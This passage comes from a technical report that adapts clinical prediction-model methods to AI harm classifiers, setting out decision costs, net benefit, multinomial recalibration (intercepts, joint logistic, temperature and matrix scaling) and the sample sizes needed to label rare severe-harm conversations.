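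Rare categories have little influence on the Brier score and the RPS. The earlier monitor always predicted 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 when the true frequencies were 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. Severe harm was four times as common as it predicted, yet its expected Brier score is 0.190, only 4% worse than the 0.183 of a monitor that reported the true frequencies. Its RPS is 2% worse and its log score 22% worse. The log score is therefore more useful for detecting underestimates of rare harms, but it becomes infinite if a monitor gives zero probability to a category that then occurs.

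*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* recommends overall scores mainly for comparing models on the same data, because the values mean little by themselves. A monitor that had no information about individual conversations and always predicted 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 would have a Brier score of 0.335 on the invented validation set, so a score of 0.30 would be a small improvement.

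### Choosing the cheapest action

None of these scores takes into account what the company does with a prediction. Decision theory does this by assigning a cost to each combination of action and outcome, then choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the company can allow a conversation, send it to a human reviewer or block it:

| Action | Cost if no harm | Cost if moderate harm | Cost if severe harm |
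|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Review | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Block | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a conversation has probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. On average, allowing it costs 0.07 × 5 + 0.03 × 100 = 3.35, reviewing it costs 0.90 + 0.14 + 0.30 = 1.34, and blocking it costs 7.20 + 0.07 = 7.27. Review costs the least, even though the conversation is 90% likely to be harmless. If the probabilities are instead 0.95, 0.047 and 0.003, allowing costs 0.54, reviewing 1.07 and blocking 7.65, so the company should allow the conversation.

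From the first two rows of the table, review has a lower expected loss than allowing when $4p_m + 91p_s > 1$, where $p_m$ and $p_s$ are the probabilities of moderate and severe harm. If moderate harm is impossible, a 1.1% probability of severe harm is enough to justify a review. Conversations with the same 70% probability of harm can therefore need different actions. Probabilities of 0.30 for no harm, 0.69 for moderate harm and 0.01 for severe harm call for a review, but 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 call for a block.

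Costs also show whether a difference in scores matters. The company would block the conversation with either monitor A or monitor B, so A's better RPS doesn't change the decision. The faulty update left the PDI unchanged but would lead the company to block every conversation, at an average cost of 6.55 on the validation set. Reviewing every conversation without a monitor would cost 1.60 on average, and acting with perfect knowledge of the labels would cost 0.15. A monitor is useful only if the average cost of using it, including its running costs, is below 1.60.

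### Net benefit at one cut-off

Clinical researchers usually simplify this to two actions and a yes/no outcome. Let $t$ be the probability at which acting is just worthwhile. At that point, the expected benefit of acting on a true case, $t \times$ benefit, equals the expected harm of acting on a false alarm, $(1-t) \times$ harm. The harm of a false alarm is therefore $t/(1-t)$ times the benefit of catching a true case. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes net benefit in these terms, with a caught case worth 1:

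$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

$TP$ is the number of flagged cases that reach the severity cut-off, $FP$ is the number of flagged cases that don't, and $n$ is the total number of cases.

In the ADNEX test, surgeons who chose advanced surgery when the predicted risk of malignancy was at least 10% would have performed it on 414 women with a malignant tumour and 164 without. The net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.44. Performing advanced surgery on everyone would have had a net benefit of 0.43, because almost half of the women had a malignant tumour and a 10% threshold implies that unnecessary surgery is a fairly small harm. So despite its c statistic of 0.91, the model has a modest advantage at this threshold, equivalent to detecting about 1.4 more cancers per 100 women with no extra unnecessary surgery.

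Suppose the monitor flags 120 of the 1,000 conversations at a 10% threshold for severe harm, and 40 of those 120 are severe. Its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.080/9 = 0.031. Flagging nothing scores 0 and flagging everything scores −0.056, so using the monitor is better than either.

A badly calibrated model can be worse than no model. If ADNEX's risks were divided by 100, its c statistic would stay at 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold. Net benefit would fall from 0.44 to 0, compared with 0.43 for treating everyone. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) calls a model clinically harmful if at some threshold it does worse than the better of treating everyone and treating no one.

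A related measure, expected cost, can hide this problem because the tester can pick whichever threshold works best on the data. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as operating unnecessarily, that ratio implies a threshold of 10%, but ADNEX did best at 6% because it underestimated the risks. A company that acts on the probabilities without adjusting them should prefer net benefit, which keeps the threshold at the level that ratio implies.

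A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, because users may disagree about how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed case. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that the area above a suitably rescaled curve, up to the prevalence, equals a Brier or log score restricted to the same range of thresholds. An ordinary Brier score therefore covers every threshold, including those nobody would use. If the company would never wait for a 50% probability of severe harm before acting, performance at that threshold has little bearing on the monitor's value. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) trains a yes/no model directly on a weighted sum of net benefits at several thresholds.

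Some extensions of net benefit allow more than two actions. *Decision Curve Analysis for Personalized Treatment Choice between Multiple Options* (Chalkou and colleagues, 2023) compares strategies for choosing among several treatments. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) covers yes/no outcomes where the decision lies on a continuum, such as how intensively to treat. Neither extends net benefit to several outcome categories. The company could calculate net benefit separately at the "any harm" and "severe" cut-offs, but for three actions the average cost from its own table is more direct.

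### Who sets the costs

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* argues that thresholds should be chosen for medical rather than statistical reasons. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries arrived at a range of 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated, and at 40% up to 1.5. A common statistical shortcut is to choose the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, which for a well-calibrated model sets the threshold at the prevalence. If 5% of conversations were severe, a company that used this shortcut would, without having decided to, treat a missed severe conversation as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

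The same mistake can also affect people differently. As its title indicates, *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) concerns subgroups with different utilities. An AI monitor's wrongful block might only annoy most users but seriously hinder a nurse who asks about overdoses. With the loss values above, and no chance of moderate harm, blocking is better than review once the probability of severe harm exceeds 41%. If a wrongful block had a loss of 40 for the nurse instead of 8, that threshold would rise to 80%. The company also decides on behalf of people outside the conversation, who may suffer most if it allows something dangerous.

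One objection is that nobody can assign a value to severe harm. Clinicians have raised this too. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning during breast irradiation* notes that the profit from a right decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

The usual reply is that any threshold already implies how much catching a case matters relative to avoiding a false alarm, even if nobody states it. A company that calls in a reviewer only when the probability of severe harm is at least 1% is treating catching a severe conversation as 99 times as important as avoiding a false alarm. *The continuous net benefit* makes this point formally by deriving relative utilities from the threshold.

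This reply seems right but incomplete. A threshold may reflect how many reviewers a company can afford rather than how bad it thinks the harm is. One threshold also gives only one ratio, whereas the table for three actions and three outcomes contains several.

A company often doesn't need an exact figure for the loss from allowing severe harm. In the two examples above, it would review the first conversation and allow the second for any loss between 33 and about 280. The objection is stronger for catastrophic harms. If the loss from allowing one were a million, a severe-harm probability of about one in a million would justify a review, and no validation set of realistic size could show whether the monitor's probabilities were right at that level.

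### What to report

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the guidance on 32 measures. It recommends the c statistic, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of predicted probabilities for each outcome category. For the monitor's three categories, the closest equivalents would be pairwise c statistics, a calibration curve for each category, net benefit at each cut-off or the average cost, and a plot of the predicted probabilities of severe harm for harmless, moderate and severe conversations.

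The preprint warns against 15 of the 32 measures and is most critical of F1, which the developers of Qwen3Guard and SafeAtlas-VL report. F1 ignores correctly cleared cases and how the threshold weighs missed cases against false alarms. When the team corrected ADNEX's probabilities, all the strictly proper scores improved, but F1 and accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse, so a developer who relied on F1 would have rejected the correction. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review that includes 557 studies of medical AI agents, finds that most still emphasise accuracy, the c statistic and F1.

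### Handing uncertain cases to people

Many systems choose cases for human review by uncertainty instead of expected loss. In selective prediction, a model handles the cases where its uncertainty is low and defers the rest to a person. If its uncertainty estimates are informative, performance on the cases it handles should improve as it defers more.

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested this on intensive-care patients who could have any of 25 conditions. Its main model, MedFuse, combined health records with chest X-rays and had an average c statistic of 0.739 on all cases, compared with 0.681 for a model that used only the records. But when MedFuse deferred its most uncertain cases, its c statistic fell to 0.705, averaged over different amounts of deferral.

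Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the fall to miscalibration that differs between patients with and without a condition. MedFuse's average ECE was 2.1%, but it was 49.2% among patients who had the condition and 8.9% among those who did not. Deferral tended to help less for conditions with a larger ECE among affected patients, and two other models that combined the same kinds of data showed the same pattern. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the c statistic with deferral to 0.764. The researchers nevertheless describe the gains as dependent on the condition and rarely statistically significant.

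The 49.2% is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks, because the study calculates this error only among patients who turned out to have the condition. Suppose 5% of patients have a condition and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. A perfectly calibrated model gives every patient a 5% probability, but the observed frequency among affected patients is 100%, so the error is 95 percentage points. In the study, one condition had an overall ECE of 0.58% and an error of 91.64% among affected patients. Part of the fall could also occur in a calibrated model, because the most uncertain predictions for a rare condition usually belong to the patients at highest risk, and deferring those patients leaves a group that is harder to rank.

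The study is still a good reason for the company to check deferral separately for each category of harm. Deferring the most uncertain predictions can also send the wrong conversations to reviewers, even when every probability is right. By entropy, the study's measure of uncertainty, a prediction of 0.80, 0.199 and 0.001 is more uncertain than one of 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02, so the monitor would defer the first conversation before the second. But given how the company weighs the harms, the second conversation needs a reviewer because allowing it has the higher expected harm.

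## Recalibrating category probabilities

If a validation shows that the monitor's probabilities are wrong, the company can often correct them by recalibration, which uses new labelled data to adjust the output probabilities without retraining the monitor. Clinical statisticians and machine-learning researchers use almost the same formulas for this, but they have different ways of deciding how complex the correction should be. It has to be complex enough to remove the errors, but not so complex that it fits the noise in a small sample.

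### From no change to a new model

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* lists three commonly recommended kinds of update: recalibration, re-estimating the effects of individual predictors, and adding new predictors. In a 2017 paper, Van Calster and colleagues worked out how to apply these updates to multinomial models, which predict probabilities for several mutually exclusive categories.

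The simplest correction adds an intercept to each of the model's log-ratios $L_k = \log(p_k/p_1)$:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=k)}{P(Y=1)} = a_k + L_k$$

In the batch where reviewers found half as much moderate harm as the monitor predicted and twice as much severe harm, the intercepts were −0.69 and 0.69. The correction therefore halves the odds of moderate harm against no harm and doubles the odds of severe harm against no harm. For example, it changes a conversation's probabilities of no harm, moderate harm and severe harm from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20.

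New intercepts can't make predictions less extreme. Joint logistic recalibration can, because it also estimates slopes and cross-slopes:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=k)}{P(Y=1)} = a_k + \sum_{j=2}^{K} b_{kj}L_j$$

This is the joint calibration model from earlier, except that the company now uses its fitted values as the new probabilities. Suppose the monitor gives a conversation probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90, and the fit yields two slopes of 0.5, with intercepts and cross-slopes of zero. The calculation has three steps:

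1. The log-ratios are log(0.08/0.02) = 1.39 for moderate harm and log(0.90/0.02) = 3.81 for severe harm.
2. Halving them gives 0.69 and 1.90, which correspond to odds of 2.0 and 6.7 against no harm.
3. Dividing 1, 2.0 and 6.7 by their sum, 9.7, gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.21 and 0.69.

The company would block this conversation either way. But in a second conversation, the same correction changes probabilities of 0.95, 0.047 and 0.003 to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. With the costs from the previous section, the company would have allowed this conversation before the correction and should now review it. When a monitor is overconfident, its more dangerous error may be giving severe harm too low a probability.

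The last option is to refit the model, which means estimating all its weights again from the new data. The table gives the number of parameters for $K$ categories and $Q$ predictors.

| Correction | Parameters | With 3 categories and 3 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| New intercepts | K−1 | 2 |
| Joint logistic recalibration | K(K−1) | 6 |
| Refitting | (Q+1)(K−1) | 8 |

Joint recalibration is pointless when a model has fewer predictors than categories, because refitting the model then needs no more parameters than joint recalibration does. This doesn't apply to a guard model with billions of weights. Refitting one means training it further, which a company can't do if it sees only the outputs, so the most it can do is joint recalibration.

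A new intercept and a positive slope can change the order of the predictions when there are several categories, but never with a yes/no outcome. Suppose one conversation has probabilities of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, and another has 0.30, 0.52 and 0.18, where the last number is the probability of severe harm. That probability is higher for the first conversation, but after the intercept correction above it is 0.35 for the first and 0.39 for the second.

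### A pregnancy model at two hospitals

Van Calster and colleagues tested these corrections on M4, a model for women with a positive pregnancy test whose pregnancy does not show on an ultrasound scan. M4 predicts whether the pregnancy has failed, is in the womb but too early to see, or is ectopic (growing outside the womb, which can be dangerous). Women have a urine test after two weeks if the model predicts a failed pregnancy, another scan after one week if it predicts one in the womb, and a scan and blood test after two days if it predicts an ectopic one.

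M4 uses two measurements of the pregnancy hormone hCG, taken 48 hours apart. With $m$ as the logarithm of their average and $r$ as the ratio of the second to the first, minus 1.17, its equations are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{failed})}{P(\text{womb})} = 5.88 - 1.18m - 5.56r + 2.05r^2$$

$$\log\frac{P(\text{ectopic})}{P(\text{womb})} = 0.39 - 0.06m - 0.26r - 3.93r^2$$

If a woman's hCG doubles from 400 to 800, M4 gives a 94% probability of a pregnancy in the womb and 5% of an ectopic one. If it rises by only 17%, with the same average of 600, both probabilities are 46%.

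The developers built M4 on data from 197 women at St George's Hospital in London, only 12 of whom had an ectopic pregnancy. Van Calster and colleagues then tested it on 1,422 later patients at the same hospital (128 with an ectopic pregnancy) and 873 patients at Queen Charlotte's and Chelsea Hospital (126 with one). The next table shows M4's calibration before any correction and its slopes after joint recalibration.

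| Measure | Later patients | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept, failed against womb | 1.19 | 0.27 |
| Intercept, ectopic against womb | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Slope, failed against womb | 0.82, then 0.98 | 0.63, then 1.00 |
| Slope, ectopic against womb | 0.71, then 0.97 | 0.44, then 0.98 |

Among the later patients, the odds of a failed pregnancy against one in the womb were about 3.3 times what M4 predicted before correction. A change in how common the outcomes were can't explain this underprediction, because failed pregnancies had become slightly less common relative to those in the womb. The calibration slopes were all below 1, so the predictions were too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. New intercepts bring the calibration intercepts to zero on the data used to estimate them, but only joint recalibration improved the slopes.

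The effect on overall accuracy and ranking was smaller. The team had fitted and tested each correction on the same patients, so it resampled the patients 500 times to adjust these results for optimism.

| Correction | Brier score, later patients | Brier score, other hospital | PDI, later patients | PDI, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.172 | 0.286 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| New intercepts | 0.165 | 0.278 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
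| Joint logistic recalibration | 0.158 | 0.267 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Refitting | 0.157 | 0.266 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Refitting with progesterone added | 0.150 | 0.262 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Joint recalibration achieved more than 90% of the improvement in Brier score that refitting did. It also slightly raised some pairwise c statistics. Among the later patients, for example, the c statistic for distinguishing pregnancies in the womb from ectopic ones rose from 0.89 to 0.91. Adding a new predictor, the hormone progesterone, improved predictions for the later patients more than refitting alone did. The equivalent for a harm classifier would be to include in the correction information that the classifier lacks, such as the user's earlier conversations.

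### Testing how much correction the data support

Van Calster and colleagues chose between the corrections with a closed testing procedure, a fixed sequence of significance tests that limits the overall risk of an unnecessary update. Each test compares the refitted model with a simpler option, using the difference in −2 times the log-likelihood, which is twice the difference in the total log score:

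1. Compare refitting with the original model. If refitting is not significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare refitting with new intercepts. If it is not significantly better, use new intercepts.
3. Otherwise, compare refitting with joint recalibration. If it is not significantly better, use joint recalibration, and if it is, refit.

For M4, the differences were 241.6, 169.1 and 20.2 among the later patients and 212.1, 172.7 and 22.8 at the other hospital. All exceeded the 5% thresholds of about 15.5, 12.6 and 6.0, so the procedure led to refitting in both samples. But joint recalibration had already achieved 92% of the total gain in fit among the later patients and 89% at the other hospital (the first difference minus the third, divided by the first). Refitting did fit significantly better, but with more than 800 patients in each sample, the tests could detect an improvement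 that barely changed the Brier score and might not matter for decisions.

The procedure is more useful for preventing unnecessary changes. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, developed the version for yes/no outcomes to balance the evidence for an update against the danger of overfitting. In one of their examples, a revised model was significantly better than the original but overfitted, with a calibration slope of 0.86 at internal validation. They report that closed testing led to only a new intercept, without overfitting. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* ran the procedure in each of 24 quarters. It led to no update in 12, a new intercept in three, a new intercept and slope in four, and refitting in five.

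A company that can't refit its monitor could start from joint recalibration instead. It would test joint recalibration first against the original output and then against new intercepts alone. Each test's degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters in joint recalibration. They are six and four for three categories, and 240 and 225 for 16.

### The same formulas in machine learning

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) defined three corrections that are now standard in machine learning. The most general is matrix scaling, which multiplies the model's category scores $z$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a constant for each category:

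$$p' = \text{softmax}(Wz+b)$$

Softmax is the calculation used earlier to turn a guard model's label scores into probabilities. Vector scaling is a restricted form in which each category's new score depends only on its own old score, so $W$ is zero except on its diagonal. Temperature scaling is even more restricted. *probly* (2026), a paper on software for uncertainty in machine learning, describes it as vector scaling with all constants set to zero and the same weight, $1/T$, for every category, where $T$ is the temperature.

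Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, proposed Dirichlet calibration, which uses the log-probabilities in place of the scores. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two corrected probabilities shows how it relates to the clinical method, because the softmax denominator cancels:

$$\log\frac{p'_k}{p'_1} = (b_k-b_1) + \sum_{j=1}^{K}(w_{kj}-w_{1j})\log p_j$$

Dirichlet calibration is a multinomial logistic regression with the model's log-probabilities as predictors. Joint logistic recalibration is a special case, because each of its predictors is a difference between two log-probabilities, $L_j = \log p_j - \log p_1$. Dirichlet calibration is slightly more flexible. It has one extra free weight in each equation because it uses $K$ log-probabilities, while joint logistic recalibration uses $K-1$ log-ratios. If the tester first subtracts the average log-probability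 from each one, the extra weight becomes redundant and the two methods allow exactly the same corrections.

The next table compares the main methods in this family. Its parameter counts exclude constants and weights that cancel in the softmax, so some are lower than the counts in machine-learning papers, which are $2K$ for vector scaling and $K(K+1)$ for matrix scaling.

| Correction | Free parameters | 3 categories | 5 levels | 16 categories |
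|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New intercepts | K−1 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| New intercepts and one shared slope | K | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Vector scaling | 2K−1 | 5 | 9 | 31 |
| Joint logistic recalibration | K(K−1) | 6 | 20 | 240 |
| Dirichlet calibration | K²−1 | 8 | 24 | 255 |

The worked example with two slopes of 0.5 was temperature scaling with $T = 2$. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace this method to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used it to test the calibration of yes/no predictions. They note that medical researchers still use versions of his test, and they prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of this kind that never changes which category has the highest probability.

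Because of that property, temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged, but it also cannot correct confusion between harms. The monitor that always predicted 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, when the true frequencies were 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, has moderate and severe harm in the wrong order, and no temperature can swap them. New intercepts of −1.39 for moderate harm and 1.39 for severe harm correct the probabilities exactly. Kull and colleagues found a similar problem in an image classifier. After temperature scaling, a test at the 1% level did not reject good calibration for the top category (p = 0.017), but a test of all the categories rejected it (p < 0.0001).

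Vector scaling is a better compromise than joint recalibration with the cross-slopes set to zero, because it treats all categories alike, so its result doesn't depend on which one is the reference. It has only one fewer parameter than full joint recalibration for the monitor's three categories, but the saving is much larger for 16.

### Shrinking the correction instead of testing it

Machine-learning researchers usually control complexity with regularisation, which penalises large corrections during fitting. Kull and colleagues penalised the constants and the weights that link different categories. Across 231 combinations of dataset and classifier, Dirichlet calibration had the best average rank of seven options on the log score. On 14 neural networks, its lead over temperature scaling was not statistically significant. To test whether the links between categories mattered, Kull and colleagues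 also removed them from a fitted, penalised matrix scaling. The results got significantly worse for eight of the 14 networks and hardly changed for the other six.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, designed penalties that depend on the number of categories and labelled cases. Their method first applies temperature scaling. It then fits a matrix in which $v_k$ is the change to category $k$'s own weight and $M_{kj}$ links category $k$ to category $j$, by minimising

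$$\text{average log score} + \frac{K}{n}\sum_k (b_k^2 + v_k^2) + \frac{K(K-1)}{n}\sum_{j\ne k}M_{kj}^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled cases. With little data, the penalties keep all these terms near zero, and the result stays close to temperature scaling. As $n$ grows, the data increasingly outweigh the penalties. The penalty on links between categories is heavier than the penalty on the other terms, by a factor of 2 with three categories and 15 with 16 categories.

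An example shows how this differs from testing. Suppose the monitor gives each of 100 conversations a probability of 0.85 for harmless, 0.10 for moderate harm and 0.05 for severe harm, and reviewers label 85 harmless, 5 moderate and 10 severe. A likelihood-ratio test of new intercepts gives p = 0.03, so the company would raise the probability of severe harm from 5% to 10% if it tested at the 5% level, but leave it at 5% if it tested at the 1% level. Penalising only the intercepts gives an estimate of 7.6%, which rises to 9.6% with 1,000 conversations in the same proportions.

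Berta and colleagues tested their method on 65 datasets, with seven types of model and three splits of each dataset, for a total of 1,365 experiments. The table shows the average change in two scores on test data. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Correction | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0024 | −0.0148 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.0032 | −0.0053 |
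| Vector scaling, structured penalty | −0.0034 | −0.0174 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.0018 | +0.0642 |
| Dirichlet calibration, one fixed penalty | −0.0023 | −0.0089 |
| Matrix scaling, structured penalty | −0.0046 | −0.0210 |

Without a penalty, matrix scaling made predictions worse on almost half of the datasets. With the structured penalty, it was significantly better than every other method on the log score. The penalty made a much larger difference for five image classifiers with 100 categories, where the full correction has 10,100 parameters by the machine-learning count. Matrix scaling lowered each classifier's log score by 0.27 to 0.97 with the structured penalty, but raised it by 8 to 38 without a penalty.

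The comparison is somewhat unfair to Dirichlet calibration, because Berta and colleagues used one default penalty for it, although its developers recommend tuning the penalty for each dataset. But Berta and colleagues also used a single default for their own method. When they tuned its penalties on half of the datasets, the tuned version did no better than the default on the other half.

In May 2026 the same team published a larger benchmark, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026). It covers about 1,800 combinations of model and dataset, including image classifiers and recent models for tabular data. It ranks dozens of corrections by how much they improve the Brier score, mainly using the win rate, which is the share of competing methods that a method beats. On its three main benchmarks with several categories, structured matrix scaling came first on average. Its win rate was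 close to 0.70 on classical tabular models, compared with less than 0.50 for uncorrected predictions, and close to 0.95 on image classifiers, compared with less than 0.20. Unpenalised matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration were barely better than temperature scaling.

The benchmark is less decisive for a monitor with three categories. On classical tabular datasets with three categories, structured matrix scaling lost more often than it won against a method that fits a separate smooth curve for each category and then rescales the results to sum to one. Structured matrix scaling came out ahead when the comparison included datasets with four or more categories. *CalArena* includes no language models, so its results are only suggestive for guard models. For image classifiers, corrections fitted to output probabilities did about as well as those fitted to raw scores, or better, which helps companies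 whose classifier comes from a supplier and reports only probabilities.

None of these studies compares closed testing with structured matrix scaling. Tests give a company a clear reason for leaving a monitor alone, which may matter if it has to justify each change to an auditor. But they lead to correcting all the categories or none, even if the data support a correction for moderate harm and not for severe harm. Penalties let each part of the correction grow with the evidence for it, so they seem better suited to classifiers with many categories. They also prevent a serious failure in which an unpenalised intercept reduces a rare category's probability to zero for every conversation because reviewers happened to find no cases of it.

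Clinical researchers use penalties too. Van Calster and colleagues tried a version of refitting that shrinks M4's weights towards their recalibrated values. They found that it corrected the slight loss of calibration caused by ordinary refitting.

### Correcting a harm classifier

The number of parameters needed to recalibrate a harm classifier depends on how many categories it has and whether they overlap. The full clinical correction has 240 parameters for 16 mutually exclusive categories and 20 for a severity grader with five levels. If the 16 categories overlap, each needs only its own intercept and slope, or 32 parameters in total. LionGuard 2 has six overlapping categories, which would need 28 parameters in total. Four have two levels of harm as well as "no harm" and would need six parameters each. The other two, insults and physical violence, have no separate levels and would need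 two each.

For the 16 exclusive categories, 2,400 labelled cases would give ten per parameter if they were spread evenly. In practice most cases are harmless, so the number of cases in the rarest categories limits how well the parameters can be estimated. Even M4 had only about 20 ectopic pregnancies per refitted weight in each new sample, not counting intercepts. The next section covers how many labelled cases a company needs.

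Recalibration also can't assign different probabilities to two conversations if the classifier gave them identical ones, no matter how many labels are available. It can make their shared probabilities right on average, but telling the conversations apart takes additional information or a new model.

Few studies have tested any of these corrections on harm classifiers, and the earlier results for guard models were mixed. The following order of steps is therefore a proposal based on the clinical and machine-learning results, not an established procedure:

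1. Decide whether the categories are exclusive. If they overlap, correct each one separately with its own intercept and slope.
2. Divide the labelled conversations into a set for fitting and a set for checking, and keep all of a user's conversations in the same set. If severe cases are too rare to divide, use cross-validation, which repeats the split so that every case serves for checking once.
3. Leave the probabilities alone if the calibration checks find no error large enough to affect a decision.
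4. Otherwise, start with new intercepts and one shared slope. This corrects both the average rates and general overconfidence, and needs only three parameters for the monitor.
5. Fit joint recalibration with structured penalties as well. Use it only if it clearly improves the log score on the checking set without making severe-harm calibration worse.
6. Repeat the checks of ranking and average cost, because a correction for several categories can change both the order of the conversations and the action for each one.
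7. If particular groups, such as conversations in one language, are still miscalibrated, add that characteristic to the correction or retrain the monitor.

Van Calster and colleagues go straight from new intercepts to the full joint model, without the fourth step. Adding this step is sensible when severe cases are rare, because every category helps to estimate the shared slope. With 50 severe cases, the company can estimate one slope much more precisely than four. If the fitting set has a different mix of harms from live traffic, the new intercepts will need a further adjustment.

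## Sampling and labelling enough severe cases

Checking or correcting calibration requires enough correctly labelled severe cases. Severe harm is usually rare, so a company may have to label a very large number of conversations to find enough cases. When a harm is this rare, even careful labellers can produce more false severe labels than true ones.

### Rules of thumb

The minimums given earlier, 100 cases for a calibration slope and 200 for a calibration curve, are rules of thumb. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, arrived at the same range by testing six published models on samples of different sizes. For models with several outcomes, Van Calster and colleagues apply this range to the smallest category. To refit such a model, they suggest at least 10 cases in that category per coefficient,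 and preferably 20. The monitor's joint recalibration has four slopes, so by this rule it would need 40 to 80 severe conversations. All these numbers come from work on yes/no outcomes, and Van Calster and colleagues say multinomial models need more research.

If 0.5% of conversations are severe, the company must label 20,000 to 40,000 random conversations to find 100 to 200 severe ones. If one in 10,000 is severe, the company must label one to two million. At two minutes per conversation, labelling a million would take one full-time reviewer about 20 years.

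### Choosing the precision first

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because they ignore the model and the setting. They recommend deciding how narrow the confidence intervals should be and calculating the sample size from that. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, set out the formulas. For the ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E), the standard error is

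$$\text{SE}(\log \text{O/E}) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\phi}{N\phi}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of labelled cases and $\phi$ is the share with the outcome. When the outcome is rare, the precision depends almost entirely on $N\phi$, the number of severe cases.

| Severe cases | Random conversations if 0.5% are severe | Random conversations if 1 in 10,000 is severe | 95% interval for a true O/E of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
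| 50 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 0.76 to 1.32 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 1 million | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 2 million | 0.87 to 1.15 |
| 400 | 80,000 | 4 million | 0.91 to 1.10 |

*P-POSSUM Falls Short* includes a similar calculation for a future model of complications after ovarian cancer surgery. Validating it would require 1,538 patients for serious complications, which affect 20%, and 18,839 for death, which affects 2%. The expected numbers of cases in those samples are much closer, at about 310 and 380.

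The calibration slope often needs more data than O/E. Riley and colleagues worked through the example of a model that predicts deterioration in adults admitted to hospital with COVID-19, 43% of whom deteriorated. Estimating the slope with an interval 0.3 wide required 949 patients, compared with 423 for O/E and 347 for the c statistic. Calibration curves from a perfectly calibrated model varied by 20 to 25 percentage points over most of the range with 233 patients (100 of whom would deteriorate), and by 5 to 15 points with 949.

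The slope is easier to estimate when the predictions are spread widely. If 0.5% of conversations were severe, an interval 0.3 wide would need about 70 severe cases for a monitor with a c statistic of 0.90, but about 200 for one with 0.75. Both figures are for a well-calibrated monitor whose predicted log-odds follow a bell curve. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) covers models used with a cut-off, such as when a company blocks every conversation above a certain probability.

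These formulas require a guess at how well the model will perform. Sadatsafavi and colleagues replace the guess with a range of plausible values and calculate the probability that a study of a given size will be precise enough. They also calculate how much the study should improve the decision about whether to use the model, measured in net benefit. In their COVID-19 example, informing that decision takes considerably fewer patients than measuring calibration precisely. A company that only wants to know whether its monitor is better than reviewing everything may therefore need fewer labels than one that acts on the exact probabilities.

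### Calculations for several categories

Riley and colleagues give no formula for validating a model with several categories. Pate, Riley and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, do cover multinomial regression, but for building a model. Their strictest requirement is usually the one that limits overfitting. For each pair of categories, the number of cases needed in those two categories is

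$$m = \frac{Q}{(S-1)\,\ln(1-R^2/S)}$$

where $Q$ is the number of predictor weights in each equation and $R^2$ measures how well the predictors separate the pair. $S$ is the factor by which the fitted weights would have to shrink to suit new data, usually set at 0.9. Dividing $m$ by the share of all cases that belong to either category gives the total sample for that pair, and the pair with the largest total decides.

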